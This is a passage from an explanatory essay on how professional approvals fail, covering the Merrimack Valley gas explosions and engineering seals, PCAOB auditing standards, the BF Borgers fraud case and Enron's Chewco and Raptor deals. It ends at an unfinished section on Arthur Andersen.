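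At one station, both sensing lines were still attached to the cast-iron pipe. On 13 September 2018, a crew about half a mile away disconnected that pipe, as instructed. The pressure in it dropped, so both regulators opened fully and sent high-pressure gas into people's stoves and boilers. The backup was useless because it measured pressure in the same abandoned pipe.

The plans should have included moving the sensing lines to the new pipe first. Columbia Gas had prepared work instructions for each planned construction activity but none for moving the lines, and its construction documents for the project did not mention them. The field engineer who prepared the plans had about a year's experience when he was assigned the project and could not yet take the licensing exam. He later said he had asked the department in charge of the regulators about the lines and had understood that he didn't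 need to do anything more.

His manager, the manager above that and the director of field engineering all had to approve the work, but none of them checked each step. Engineering and construction staff also signed three reviews of the plans. The department that maintained the sensing lines was not required to sign, and it never did. The construction leader who signed all three reviews had emailed that department in 2016 about moving the lines. The person he wrote to later left the company, and the project stopped for more than a year while the city restricted roadworks. By the time it resumed, almost all the staff had changed.

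Two of the people who approved the plans, the field engineer's manager and the director, were licensed professional engineers. Massachusetts exempted public utilities from the usual licensing requirements, so neither had to seal the plans or be in responsible charge of the project. The manager told investigators that he did not look at every step of every project, which the exemption allowed.

### How Massachusetts responded

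In *Natural Gas Distribution System Project Development and Review (Urgent)* (2018), issued two months after the explosions, the NTSB urged Massachusetts to end its exemption for public utilities and require a professional engineer's seal on their engineering drawings. It also told NiSource, Columbia's parent company, to have all relevant departments review its plans and a licensed engineer seal them.

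Massachusetts acted unusually fast. The governor signed a law on 31 December 2018, and it took effect immediately. It requires a professional engineer's stamp on plans for gas work that the state's Department of Public Utilities determines could pose a material risk to public safety. The NTSB had recommended a requirement covering all public utilities, but it accepted the narrower law.

NiSource began requiring seals on complex projects the next day. It argued that sealing every routine job would cause long delays, so it listed the kinds of work that need a seal, including new mains with more than two connections to existing pipes and work that requires a temporary bypass. The South Union Street project would have needed a seal on both grounds.

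The NTSB (2019) sent its appeal to the governors of 31 other states in October 2019. The final accident report, as corrected in 2021, gives the number of exempting states as 34.

### Would a seal have prevented the explosions?

The NTSB thought that a full review by every department, "along with the seal of approval" of a professional engineer, would probably have caught the missing step. This judgment covers both safeguards together, and the departmental review may be the more important of the two. The regulator department knew where the lines were and what they did. Without its help, a licensed engineer would have had to find them in paper records, because the company's digital maps didn't show them.

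The final report's conclusion about seals is also more cautious. The NTSB found that a stamp would show that a qualified professional had approved the plans, but it did not find that the professional would have noticed the omission. It gave the probable cause as Columbia's weak engineering management and listed the system's poor protection against excess pressure as a contributing factor. It did not mention licensing in the probable cause or the contributing factor.

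The best argument for a seal is that it might have changed what the field engineer's manager did. He was licensed and had decades of experience. If he had been in responsible charge, with his licence at stake, he would have had a strong reason to read the plans and ask what would happen to the regulators when the old pipe lost pressure. But he was also supervising nine engineers at two centres, in a year when the company aimed to replace 58 miles of pipe, and he could just as easily have stamped the plans after the same quick review, as Gillum did with the Hyatt drawings. A seal would probably have made a careful review more likely, though nobody can say by how much.

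Engineering organisations had an interest in the NTSB's conclusion. NSPE's members stand to gain work if more projects need a seal, and NSPE had opposed the exemptions since before the explosions. The NTSB quoted NSPE's arguments in its urgent report and later sought information on exemptions from NSPE and NCEES, which it described as independent organisations. Both promote licensing, and NCEES also runs the exams. Their interest doesn't make them wrong, and the NTSB has nothing to gain from more licences. But the NTSB argued from the competence, ethical duties and personal accountability of licensed engineers, and did not compare accident rates in states with and without an exemption, which would have been more persuasive evidence.

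Gas companies have the opposite interest, since they would bear the cost. According to ENR's *Mass Gas Leak Follows NTSB Final Report Call for Reforms*, the American Gas Association's response included a report on leading practices, guidance on the skills gas engineering requires, and a recommendation that its members adopt safety management systems. A company could do all of this without having a licensed engineer seal anything.

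A physical safeguard might have been more reliable than either side's proposals. In 1977 a crew in El Paso, Texas, caused a nearly identical accident by isolating a pipe with the sensing lines still attached. After Merrimack Valley, the NTSB recommended that federal regulators require protection that no single mistake or equipment failure could defeat. The valley's new system has a separate regulator at each customer's meter, so a mistake in work on the street pipes is much less likely to affect homes, whoever approved the plans.

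### Three different failures

The Hyatt's engineers already had full legal responsibility and a procedure that called for the right check. They didn't do the check, and the owner couldn't easily tell, because the firm's assurance looked the same as if they had done it. Giving Gillum more formal responsibility would have added little, but asking to see the calculations for the connection might have helped a great deal.

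In Florida, the owner did have a second firm review the bridge, but that firm missed the errors at the node. The rules for the review did not specifically cover the part of the bridge and the stage of construction where the danger lay. When the cracks appeared, the firm that had made the original mistake decided how to respond, without another outside review.

Columbia Gas had plenty of signatures and several employees who knew about the sensing lines, but nobody whose job was to bring that knowledge together and vouch for the whole plan. A seal is best suited to this kind of gap, provided the engineer who applies it has the time and records to find out what the others know.

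## What must an auditor have done before signing an opinion?

The PCAOB's *AS 1000*, the standard on auditors' general responsibilities, allows an audit firm to give a favourable opinion only if it has followed the PCAOB's standards and gathered enough evidence to conclude that the accounts are fair. A firm that skips this work breaks the rules even if the accounts turn out to be correct, much as an engineer in North Carolina commits misconduct by stamping a design without doing the required work, even if the design is sound.

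The engagement partner directs the checking of the accounts from start to finish. The auditor has to stay out of preparing them, which is management's responsibility, whereas an engineer has to control a design before sealing it.

### What the opinion covers

The firm gives its opinion on the accounts "taken as a whole", so it does not vouch for each figure separately. It also does not tell investors that the company is well run or that its shares are worth buying. A company that loses money every year can receive a favourable opinion if its accounts show the losses properly. If there is substantial doubt that the company can stay in business, the auditor must add a paragraph about it, but the opinion can remain favourable.

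Some audits also cover the company's internal controls, and the audit firm then gives an opinion on those too. The two opinions can differ. A company with ineffective controls may still have correct accounts, perhaps because the auditors found the errors and the company fixed them in time.

Investors and auditors are most likely to disagree about what the opinion promises on fraud. Under AS 1000, the firm must obtain reasonable assurance that the accounts contain no material misstatement, "whether due to error or fraud". Auditors sometimes prefer to begin with the limits of this duty. The SEC, in *The Auditor's Responsibility for Fraud Detection*, called that attitude "deeply concerning" because it could make auditors less sceptical and so less likely to find fraud. The duty does have limits, because a manager who forges invoices and persuades a supplier to confirm them can fool a competent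 auditor. But an auditor who missed a fraud still has to show that the audit was good enough to have a fair chance of finding it.

### How much assurance is reasonable?

Under AS 1000, an auditor obtains reasonable assurance by reducing audit risk, the risk of giving the wrong opinion on materially misstated accounts, to "an appropriately low level". The standard does not quantify reasonable assurance.

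Audit risk is roughly the chance that the accounts contain a material error multiplied by the chance that the audit misses it. Suppose an audit firm will accept a risk of 5%. If a company has a 20% chance of a material error, the firm can accept tests that miss one such error in four, because a quarter of 20% is 5%. If the chance of an error is 50%, the tests can miss only one in ten. Nobody can measure these probabilities precisely, but the calculation shows why a company with weak controls and an ambitious sales director needs a more thorough audit than a company with neither, even though both will receive an opinion with the same wording.

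### How materiality decides what to test

Before testing anything, the auditors decide how large an error would have to be to matter to a reasonable investor. Suppose a retailer earns $200 million a year before tax, and its auditors decide that a $10 million error, 5% of those earnings, would be material. Several accounts might contain errors at once, so the auditors set a smaller limit for each one, called tolerable misstatement. For the retailer's inventory, they choose $6 million. They decide that errors below $300,000 are "clearly trivial" and not worth recording.

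| Where the stock is | Value in the accounts | Most by which it could be overstated | What the auditors might do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main warehouse | $90 million | $90 million | Count the goods there |
| 30 shops | $4 million each, $120 million in total | $4 million in any one shop | Visit a sample of shops |
| Repair depot | $1 million | $1 million | Nothing, unless something looks odd |

The main warehouse could hide a material error by itself, so the auditors go there. If they find $60 million of goods instead of $90 million, the error is three times the threshold, and the company must correct its accounts or do without a favourable opinion. No single shop could hide a material error, but three shops that each reported $4 million of goods they didn't have would together exceed $10 million. The auditors therefore check some of the shops and add up the errors they find. They may never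 visit the depot. (The table deals only with overstatement. A depot recorded at $1 million could in principle contain $20 million of goods, so auditors also need ways to look for things that are missing from the accounts.)

The same $30 million error might not matter at a larger company. If the retailer earned $2 billion, 5% of that would be $100 million, and the audit firm could properly sign accounts that still contained the error. The retailer might also have so many warehouses that the auditors visited only some of them and never found the error. However, even a small error may be material if it hides a bribe or turns a loss into a profit.

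American audit firms don't have to publish the materiality threshold they used. An investor who reads that the accounts are fair "in all material respects" therefore has to guess whether the auditors would have worried about a $10 million error or only a $100 million one.

### Supervising the team

Junior staff do much of the counting and checking, and the PCAOB's AS 1201 governs how more senior auditors supervise them. Supervisors must first tell each person the purpose of their tests, which tests to do, when and how extensively to do them, and what might affect the results. Someone sent to count stock should know, for example, that the warehouse manager's bonus depends on the count, or that lorries often move goods between sites overnight. Without that information, they could count every box correctly and not realise that another auditor had counted the same boxes at another site the day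 before.

Supervisors must also direct staff to bring them significant problems. Each team member must raise any disagreement or concern they believe is significant to the accounts or the opinion, however it arose. A junior auditor who thinks the partner has accepted a bad explanation is supposed to tell someone, although this can be hard to do.

A reviewer then has to decide whether the staff member did the test and recorded it, whether the test achieved its purpose, and whether the results support the conclusion. A test can meet one of these requirements and fail another. For example, a record that 400 boxes were in the right place is little evidence of what they contained if nobody opened any of them.

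How closely an auditor must supervise work depends on the size and complexity of the company, the task, the risk of a material misstatement, and the knowledge and ability of the person doing the work. A new graduate checking the petty cash may need less supervision than an experienced colleague checking a disputed $90 million contract. The rules for engineers in North Carolina and New Jersey leave this judgement mostly to the engineer, whereas the PCAOB requires auditors to match supervision to risk.

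Large companies often need auditors in several countries, some from outside the lead auditor's firm. The lead auditor has to tell each outside firm in writing what to examine, what the risks are, and how large a misstatement is tolerable. The outside firm describes the tests it plans to run, and the lead auditor reviews the plan and decides whether it needs changes. Afterwards, the outside firm confirms in writing that it followed the instructions, or explains where it didn't, and sends the records the lead auditor asked for. Where the risk is higher, the lead auditor may have to design the tests itself.

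If a second audit firm supervises a third, the lead auditor can leave some of the review of the third firm's work to the second, but has to evaluate how well the second firm supervised. The lead auditor may then see little or none of the third firm's work, and depends on its own assessment of the second firm's judgement.

### What the partner must read

The engagement partner must judge whether the important decisions were sound and whether the evidence supports the opinion. The partner must also confirm from the file that the team carried out the audit as planned, dealt properly with the problems people raised, and identified everything the firm must report, for instance to the company's directors. The partner must read at least the records of significant findings and everything that the second reviewer, described below, has to read.

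This gives auditors more practical guidance on how much they must look at before signing than most engineers get. Like the manager at Columbia Gas, an engagement partner doesn't look at every step. But the partner can't choose the steps by convenience, because the rule directs their attention to the most important judgements.

The weakness is that the partner depends on others to recognise which matters are important. At Columbia Gas, the missing step in the plans was dangerous because nobody who approved them had noticed it. An audit partner could likewise read every document marked as significant and miss a significant one that nobody had marked. Telling staff about the risks in advance is meant to reduce this danger and probably does, but only for risks that someone has thought of.

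Colleagues who help the partner supervise must also follow AS 1201. If a manager reviews the warehouse count carelessly, the manager has broken the rules, and the partner still has to answer for the audit. The partner's responsibility closely resembles the non-delegable duty that the Missouri court imposed on the Hyatt's engineers, although the PCAOB wrote its rule in advance and specified what the partner has to do to meet it.

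### Relying on a specialist

Some figures in a company's accounts depend on knowledge that auditors don't have. A company that promises its workers pensions needs an actuary to estimate what it will owe them decades from now. An oil company's value depends on what geologists believe is underground. The partner must still reach a conclusion about these figures, so AS 1201 has an appendix on supervising specialists the audit firm employs in fields other than accounting and auditing. The PCAOB treats tax and information technology as parts of accounting and auditing, so the ordinary rules apply to experts in those.

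The partner, or a colleague helping to supervise, first agrees with the specialist on how to divide the work. In the pension example, they would settle who tests the list of employees and their ages, who decides whether the assumptions are reasonable, and who judges the method of calculation. The partner or colleague also tells the actuary about the company and any likely problems, and reminds the actuary to be sceptical. The specialist then writes a report on the work and its results.

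A supervisor who isn't an actuary can still check much of that report, including whether the actuary did the agreed work and whether the findings fit the other evidence. If the actuary assumed that 2% of employees leave each year, and the payroll records show 10%, the supervisor doesn't need to understand the formula to know that something is wrong. Supervisors also have to look for restrictions or disclaimers that limit how far they can use the report. If the work doesn't provide enough evidence or appears to contradict the accounts, someone has to do more work.

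The supervisor would probably find it harder to notice a mistake inside the method. The PCAOB lists an inappropriate method, or an important assumption with no reasonable basis, among the things that ordinarily call for more work, but someone who doesn't know the field may not recognise either. If the actuary makes a subtle error in the formula and gets a plausible answer, that answer could agree with everything else in the file. The best protection is then to choose a good specialist. How much supervision the specialist needs depends on their knowledge and ability, the risk of misstatement, and how much the auditor's conclusion depends on their work.

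Engineers in North Carolina leave any part of the work they aren't qualified for to a licensee who is. In an audit, the actuary doesn't sign off separately, and the firm's opinion covers the pension figure along with everything else. Investors get one signature for the whole set of accounts, but it comes from people who could not have produced every part of the supporting work.

### Scepticism and independence

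AS 1000 also requires auditors to exercise due professional care, which the PCAOB says concerns "what the auditor does and how well the auditor does it". This includes professional scepticism. Auditors should assume neither that managers are honest nor that they are dishonest, should weigh evidence both for and against management's claims, and should not settle for evidence that is less than persuasive. They must also consider their own possible bias. An inspector can examine scepticism by asking, for example, why an auditor accepted a manager's explanation without looking at the contract, though the attitude itself is hard to observe.

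The firm must be independent of the company in fact and in appearance. It fails this test if a reasonable investor who knew all the relevant facts would conclude that it could not judge impartially. The engineer who said the cracks in the Florida bridge were safe was assessing his own firm's design. Independence rules are meant to keep auditors out of that position, which is one reason they can't prepare the accounts they audit. But the company being audited still pays the firm's fee, which is the most obvious source of bias.

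These principles are much older than AS 1000. The PCAOB temporarily adopted a set of standards from the accountants' professional body in 2003, and combined four of them into AS 1000 more than twenty years later. *General Responsibilities of the Auditor in Conducting an Audit* (PCAOB, 2024), the release that adopted AS 1000, describes the new standard mainly as modernising and clarifying existing duties.

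### The file and the second reviewer

The records standard, AS 1215, requires the audit file to show an experienced auditor with no connection to the audit what the team did, found and concluded. It must also show who did each piece of work, who reviewed it, and when. Like the records that engineers keep in New Jersey, the file lets an outsider check that supervision took place. It also lets the partner review work done in places the partner probably did not visit, such as a warehouse.

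The 2024 release cut the time firms have to assemble the final file from 45 days to 14. The change applies to audits of financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2024, or a year later for firms that audit 100 or fewer public companies. The PCAOB argued that electronic records are quicker to assemble, that inspectors could start sooner, and that firms would have less opportunity to alter the file improperly. Such tampering was already a concern because employees of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, had destroyed documents about their work.

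Before the firm can release its opinion, someone outside the audit team has to approve it. AS 1220 calls this an engagement quality review, and the reviewer is usually another partner in the same firm. The reviewer talks to the engagement partner and reads the records of the main judgements, but doesn't repeat the audit. They must withhold approval if they know of a significant deficiency, such as a lack of evidence for an important conclusion.

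AS 1201 requires the partner to read the same records, so at least two senior people should have looked at the most important parts of the file. But both may miss something the file leaves out. A reviewer from the same firm also shares the firm's interest in keeping the client. The outside review of the Florida bridge avoided that problem but was still incomplete. An audit reviewer has a defined list of things to examine, which the bridge's reviewers largely did not have.

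### The firm signs, and a form names the partner

Since 2017 firms have had to name the engagement partner in a filing called Form AP, which also identifies the other accounting firms that took a significant part in the audit. Anyone can search these forms, so an investor can see who led a company's audit and which other audits that person has led.

Naming a partner could make that person more careful, and a later section describes research on whether it does. Even if it doesn't, the forms make it possible to count how many audits one person claims to have led. One partner in Colorado claimed more than 140 in a year.

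### BF Borgers

Benjamin Borgers owned BF Borgers, an audit firm near Denver. Foley reported in the *Financial Times* in May 2024 that the firm had built the eighth-largest client list of any American audit firm with a staff of 50, only 10 of them certified public accountants. Borgers had personally signed more than 140 opinions in the past year, far more than any other accountant in the country.

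The SEC (2024) charged Borgers and his firm with deliberately and systematically failing to follow the PCAOB's standards in audits and reviews used in more than 1,500 filings between January 2021 and June 2023. The firm had 369 clients with public filings in that period. At least 75% of the filings relied on work that didn't meet the standards.

According to the SEC, the staff, on Borgers's instructions, copied the records of a client's previous audit, changed the dates, and presented them as the records of the new one. The files described planning meetings that never happened and recorded approvals by Borgers and a second reviewer for work that neither had reviewed. *SEC permanently bans BF Borgers and its owner Benjamin Borgers*, Hamilton & Associates Law Group's account of the case, reports that Borgers gave one employee the usernames for the staff auditor, the partner and the second reviewer,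 and that the employee signed off as all three within seconds.

The firm had no second review for 1,625 filings, according to the same account. Nearly two-thirds of them were quarterly reports, which auditors examine less thoroughly than annual accounts. The firm had to sign an audit report for the annual ones, and the SEC found that more than 500 public company filings included audit reports in which the firm falsely claimed to have followed the PCAOB's standards.

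That false claim was about the audit, so the SEC did not have to prove that the clients' accounts were wrong. It told the companies that they didn't necessarily need to amend old filings solely because of the order. Many of the accounts may have been accurate, but nobody had found out whether they were, although investors had paid for that check through the companies they owned.

Borgers agreed to pay $2 million and his firm $12 million. Both accepted permanent bans on practising as accountants before the SEC, without admitting or denying its findings. More than 170 public companies had to look for a new auditor. Earlier that year, Colorado's accountancy board had fined Borgers $5,000 over his audits of retirement plans.

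Almost every safeguard in the PCAOB's standards appeared in these files, including planning, supervision, the partner's review and the second reviewer's approval. Record-keeping rules help catch a careless firm, because a missing record prompts questions. But a firm willing to lie can fabricate the records with less effort than doing the work, and an outsider who checks only for signatures won't detect it.

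Inspectors who looked at the substance of the audits found problems early. According to Hamilton & Associates Law Group, the PCAOB found deficiencies in all 7 audits it examined for a 2017 report, 8 of 9 for 2019, and all 11 for 2022. The PCAOB's 2021 report criticised the firm for increasing its public clients from 80 to 168 without enough partners to audit them. One partner was responsible for 147 audits. Working 2,000 hours a year and doing nothing else, that partner could have spent less than 14 hours on each. One second reviewer had 103 audits.

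The firm nevertheless kept signing opinions until the SEC's order in 2024. The harder problem was deciding to stop the bad work once there was evidence of it. Investors could have noticed the number of audits per partner, but someone who owns shares in one company has little reason to count its auditor's other clients.

### A certificate from the firm's leaders

The PCAOB's new quality-control standard, QC 1000, covers the firm as a whole and takes effect on 15 December 2026. Every firm will need a system for deciding which clients to accept, assigning competent people, and checking the quality of its audits. Firms that carry out audits under PCAOB standards will also have to identify what could go wrong with that system, deal with it, and evaluate the results every year. The standard also links pay to the quality of people's work, which might have restrained a firm that grew by accepting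 more clients than it could audit.

Under PCAOB's *Form QC*, as the SEC first approved it, the person with ultimate responsibility for the system and the person who runs it must then each certify that they have reviewed the report on the evaluation and that, based on their knowledge, it is complete and accurate in all material respects. They also certify that they designed the system or supervised its design, and that they have disclosed every uncorrected deficiency they are aware of. The wording resembles section 302 certifications, so leaders of audit firms will soon make much the same kind of statement about their firms as their clients' chief executives make about company reports.

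The SEC approved QC 1000 in September 2024. It was originally due to take effect in December 2025 (Federal Register, 2025), but the regulators postponed it for a year. In September 2026 the PCAOB (2026) adopted amendments intended partly to reduce costs, and the SEC approved them on 2 November, according to Bramwell (2026) in *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'*.

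The amendments let firms choose the date of their yearly evaluation, divide some of the responsible roles among several people, and give some of those roles to outsiders. They also removed a requirement for the largest firms to have an external quality-control function, in which someone from outside the firm would have taken part in examining the system. Dividing a role could make it less clear who answers for a failure. Removing the outsider leaves the firm's leaders to evaluate a system they are responsible for, with the PCAOB's inspectors as the main independent check.

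Investors also won't learn anything directly from the certificate, because firms file the form confidentially. Its value depends on whether it makes the firm's leaders look for problems, and on what inspectors do with the answers. Like an officer's certificate, it covers only what the signer knows. But leaders who asked no questions would have trouble explaining how they had evaluated the system.

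A certificate would probably not have stopped Borgers, who could have signed it as easily as he signed the opinions. It might have helped earlier, when the firm was adding clients faster than it added partners and an honest evaluation would have had to include that fact. The PCAOB also proposes to focus its inspections more on firms' quality-control systems. Its inspectors will still need to test the work in individual audits, because on paper BF Borgers had a second reviewer for everything.

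No firm has to complete its first evaluation before mid-May 2027, because the requirement begins only after five months under the new standard. The report is due within 60 days of the evaluation date.

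## How did Enron's accounts get past everyone who approved them?

Unlike the approvals BF Borgers faked, most of those at Enron, an energy trading company in Houston, were real. Enron's managers, directors and lawyers all looked at the deals that ruined its accounts, as did one of the world's five largest audit firms. Enron still published inaccurate accounts from 1997 until 2001, when it went bankrupt as the seventh-largest public company in the United States.

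*Report of Investigation* (Powers, Troubh and Winokur, 2002), written by a committee of Enron's own board, is the most detailed account of the deals. William Powers, a law school dean, and Raymond Troubh joined the board only in the company's last weeks. Herbert Winokur had chaired the board's finance committee during the events, so only Powers and Troubh wrote the passages that judge the board. The committee couldn't force anyone to talk. Andrew Fastow, Enron's finance chief, and his subordinate Michael Kopper told it very little, and the audit firm, Arthur Andersen, refused to let it interview the staff involved. The report's figures are therefore more reliable than its account of what each person knew.

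### Chewco's missing capital

In 1993 Enron and CalPERS, California's public pension fund, set up an investment partnership called JEDI. CalPERS contributed $250 million in cash and Enron contributed the same amount in its own shares. Because the two controlled JEDI jointly, Enron could leave JEDI's debts off its balance sheet and record only its share of the gains and losses.

By 1997 Enron wanted CalPERS to join a larger partnership, but believed CalPERS would not invest in both that and JEDI. CalPERS agreed to leave JEDI for $383 million. If Enron had taken over the stake, it would have had to put JEDI's debts on its own books, so it helped Kopper create a new partner, Chewco.

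Chewco was a special purpose entity, a business set up for one narrow task. Under the accounting rules of the time, Enron could treat Chewco as separate only if an independent owner controlled it and had contributed at least 3% of its capital. That money had to stay at risk throughout, so contributions with guaranteed repayment didn't count.

Enron and Kopper could not find an outsider willing to invest. Chewco bought the stake in November 1997 entirely with bank loans that Enron guaranteed. The Enron employees involved understood that this broke the rule, and they planned to replace the loans by the end of the year. The replacement, in December, looked like this:

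| Source of Chewco's money | Amount | Share of total | Could an outside investor lose it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan from Barclays Bank | $240 million | 62.6% | No, it was a loan with Enron's guarantee |
| Advance from JEDI | $132 million | 34.4% | No, it came from the partnership Chewco was buying into |
| Barclays "equity loans", passed through two companies behind Chewco | $11.4 million | 3.0% | At most $4.8 million, because a cash deposit protected the other $6.6 million |
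| Kopper and his associate William Dodson | $125,000 | 0.03% | Yes, but Kopper worked for Enron |

The "equity loans" were supposed to supply the 3%. The paperwork called them certificates and called the interest "yield", so that Barclays could treat the money as a loan while Enron treated it as an investment. Powers and colleagues say this was not unusual at the time. But Barclays also demanded a $6.6 million deposit as security. JEDI provided the cash from the sale of one of its businesses, so the partnership was protecting its own supposed outside investor against loss.

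Subtracting the deposit from the $11.5 million of supposed equity leaves $4.9 million, or about 1.3% of Chewco's capital. Even that figure is too high, because it counts the rest of the Barclays money as an investment. Without that money, the only equity was $125,000, about three cents for every $100 of capital.

### What the shortfall did to the accounts

Chewco was $6.6 million short, and any shortfall meant failing the test, so Enron should have included Chewco in its own accounts from the start. JEDI could stay out only if Chewco did, so Enron should have included JEDI too. Correcting both errors added $711 million to Enron's debt for 1997 alone.

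| Year | Profit Enron first reported | Reduction from including Chewco and JEDI | Reduction as a share of profit | Increase in reported debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | $105 million | $28 million | 27% | $711 million |
| 1998 | $703 million | $133 million | 19% | $561 million |
| 1999 | $893 million | $153 million | 17% | $685 million |
| 2000 | $979 million | $91 million | 9% | $628 million |

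(Each debt figure is the correction to that year's balance, so adding them up would count the same loans several times.)

Profit probably fell because Enron had been counting income that a company can't earn from itself. JEDI owned 12 million Enron shares, and when their price rose, Enron recorded some of the increase as profit, including $126 million in the first quarter of 2000. When the price fell a year later, Enron left its $90 million portion of the loss out of its accounts. JEDI also paid Enron a yearly management fee. In March 1998, Enron relabelled most of that fee as a "required payment" and immediately recorded $25.7 million of income for a period running to 2003.

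### The Raptors

Chewco hid Enron's debt, and four vehicles called the Raptors, created in 2000, hid its losses. Enron owned stakes in other companies and recorded changes in their value as profit or loss every quarter. A company can hedge against a fall in value by paying an outsider to bear the loss, but many of Enron's stakes were too large and too hard to sell for any outsider to agree. Enron instead had the Raptors promise to cover the losses, and gave three of them its own shares, or contracts to receive its shares, to pay with.

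If one of the stakes lost $100 million, a Raptor would owe Enron $100 million. Enron would record that as income, which would offset the loss in its reported profit. But the Raptor could pay only with the shares Enron had given it, so Enron's shareholders would still be $100 million poorer. The fourth Raptor was even weaker, because it held shares in the company whose losses it was supposed to cover.

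The outside 3% came from LJM2, a partnership that Fastow managed and partly owned while he was Enron's finance chief. LJM2 put $30 million into each Raptor, on the unwritten understanding that it would get roughly $40 million back before any hedging began. Once it had been repaid, it had little reason to protect the Raptor's interests. In about mid-September 2000, for example, the two sides agreed a set of hedges and dated them 3 August, when shares in one of the companies covered, Avici Systems, had peaked at $162.50. Avici had since fallen to about $95, so the earlier date let Enron offset nearly $75 million of losses that had already happened, which an independent counterparty would not have agreed to cover.

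The arrangement could last only while Enron's share price held up. In late 2000 and early 2001, Enron's shares and its investments fell together, and by the end of March the Raptors were $504 million short. Enron gave them more than $800 million of new contracts for its own shares, and recorded a loss of only $36.6 million. It closed the Raptors in September and announced a $544 million charge on 16 October. Enron reported pre-tax profits of $1.5 billion for the last five quarters before the bankruptcy, excluding the cost of closing the Raptors. Without the Raptors, it would have reported $429 million.

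### What the managers checked

Fastow first wanted to run Chewco himself. Lawyers told him that Enron would have to disclose this to shareholders and that its code of conduct required the chairman's approval. Kopper ran it instead. Kopper was junior enough that Enron did not have to disclose his role, but he still needed approval from the chairman, Kenneth Lay, who said nobody had asked him. Jeffrey Skilling, then Lay's deputy, said he had approved Kopper's role on Fastow's recommendation, but the code did not allow Skilling to give that approval.

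Several employees had a chance to notice the Barclays deposit. Powers and colleagues collected evidence that Ben Glisan, who was responsible for the accounting, attended meetings where people discussed it, though he later said he hadn't known about it. An Enron officer signed both the letter permitting the deposit and the authorisation to send the money, but remembered neither.

For deals with Fastow's later partnerships, the board required approval from Richard Causey, the chief accounting officer, and Richard Buy, the chief risk officer. Fastow later told directors that Skilling approved every deal too. All three saw their role as reviewers narrowly. Causey mainly checked that the right people in the business unit had signed, and Buy mainly assessed the risk to Enron. Skilling said he would sign if Causey and Buy had. The business units were supposed to negotiate a good price, but in at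 least 13 deals the people negotiating for Enron reported directly or indirectly to Fastow, who also ran the partnerships.

The approval form came with boxes already ticked, and managers only had to sign it. One question was whether any third party had advised Enron that the deal was unfair, and a manager who had consulted nobody could truthfully answer no. Managers signed the form for the first Raptor more than a month after the date on the deal documents, and the form for another about six months after the deal closed. The investigators found no form for a third Raptor.

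Even a careful check could fail if the person doing it lacked an important fact. When Enron rescued the Raptors in March 2001, it valued some of the new share contracts at a 23% discount because the Raptors could not sell or hedge the shares for four years. Enron's research group did the analysis behind the discount, but nobody told the group that Enron was also protecting the Raptors against a fall in the share price, which undermined the reason for the discount. The head of the group found out months later and told Andersen and Enron's accountants that the discount and the protection couldn't be reconciled.

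Some employees did object. Jeffrey McMahon, the treasurer, went to Skilling in March 2000. According to McMahon's notes, he told Skilling that he was negotiating against his own boss, Fastow, and felt pressure to accept deals that were bad for shareholders. Skilling remembered the conversation as being about McMahon's pay. McMahon soon moved to another job in the company, and Glisan, his successor, led the design of the Raptors. That September an in-house lawyer, Stuart Zisman, warned that most of the investments going into the Raptors were bad, and that Enron might appear to be "cooking" its books. Senior colleagues thought he was wrong and did nothing. Neither McMahon's warning nor Zisman's reached the board.

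### What the board asked

The board's executive committee considered Chewco in a conference call in November 1997. Its members saw a diagram that showed $11 million of "equity" from Chewco but not where Chewco would get it. Nobody was putting up that money at the time, and no director asked who would. Fastow told the committee that Chewco was not affiliated with Enron. Kopper was on the call, but the minutes do not mention his role in Chewco. The committee approved the loan guarantees.

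The directors knew about Fastow's partnerships. Enron's code of conduct banned employees from profiting from a business that dealt with the company, unless the chairman decided that this would do no harm. Lay waived the ban for Fastow and asked the board to ratify his decision. The directors did so for the first partnership, LJM1, in June 1999, during a one-hour telephone meeting that also covered a share split, a corporate jet and a power plant in the Middle East, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002). Some directors later pointed to an outside accounting firm's opinion that the terms were fair, but that opinion arrived about seven weeks after they voted.

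The board approved LJM2 that October and, a year later, a third partnership that never did any business. The directors knew that Fastow would be buying from his own employer and would know how badly it needed to sell. They believed that the managers' approvals and a yearly review by the audit committee would control the risk.

The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that the reviews lasted between 15 and 30 minutes. For the first, Causey gave the audit committee one sheet of paper listing eight of the ten deals, each described in ten words or less. Committee members never asked to see an approval form, which was usually a few pages long. If they had, they would have found missing signatures. Directors also agreed in October 2000 that their compensation committee should examine what Fastow earned from the partnerships. It apparently never did, and he made more than $30 million.

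When the finance committee considered the first Raptor in May 2000, it saw a chart that listed "accounting scrutiny" among the main risks, with the reassurance that Causey and Andersen had reviewed the deal. Notes apparently taken by Enron's corporate secretary at the meeting include the words "Does not transfer economic risk". This was the central defect, because a hedge has to transfer risk. The committee recommended the deal, and the full board approved it the next day.

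The directors told the Senate investigators that they had worked hard, asked probing questions and relied on managers and advisers who hid the truth. This defence is fair for Chewco. It is also fair for the fourth Raptor and the March 2001 rescue, which managers apparently never brought to the board. It is much weaker for the other Raptors and Fastow's conflict of interest, because the directors had been given those facts.

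### What the lawyers left to others

Enron's outside law firm, Vinson & Elkins, prepared Chewco's legal documents in about 48 hours. It also drafted the letter of 30 December 1997 that allowed the Barclays deposit, so the decisive fact was in its own paperwork. But whether the deposit broke the 3% rule was an accounting question, and Troubh and Winokur thought it would be wrong to blame lawyers for missing the problem. (Powers took no part in judging the firm, which was a major donor to his law school.) As with the gas regulators in Massachusetts, the people with the crucial information were not responsible for recognising what it meant.

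Troubh and Winokur faulted Vinson & Elkins for not being more critical of what Enron told its shareholders. Enron's in-house lawyers and directors relied on the firm's advice about those disclosures. The directors also expected the firm to warn them about anything troubling in the document that LJM2 sent to potential investors, and one director threw away a posted copy unread. The document said that Fastow, Kopper and Glisan would run the partnership, and presented their inside knowledge of Enron as an advantage. The lawyers who reviewed drafts focused on making sure that the offer did not appear to come from Enron.

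In August 2001 Sherron Watkins, an accountant who worked for Fastow, warned Lay that Enron might "implode in a wave of accounting scandals". Lay and the company's general counsel asked Vinson & Elkins to investigate her warning, even though the firm had worked on the deals and Watkins objected for that reason. They agreed that the firm would not question Andersen's accounting. The firm spoke to eight Enron officers and two Andersen partners before it interviewed Watkins.

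On 15 October the firm reported that a wider investigation wasn't necessary. It noted that Causey, Buy and professionals throughout the company had "uniformly approved" the deals. The firm was using these approvals as evidence that nothing was wrong, although Watkins had questioned whether they were any good. Enron announced the Raptor losses on 16 October.

### What Andersen knew

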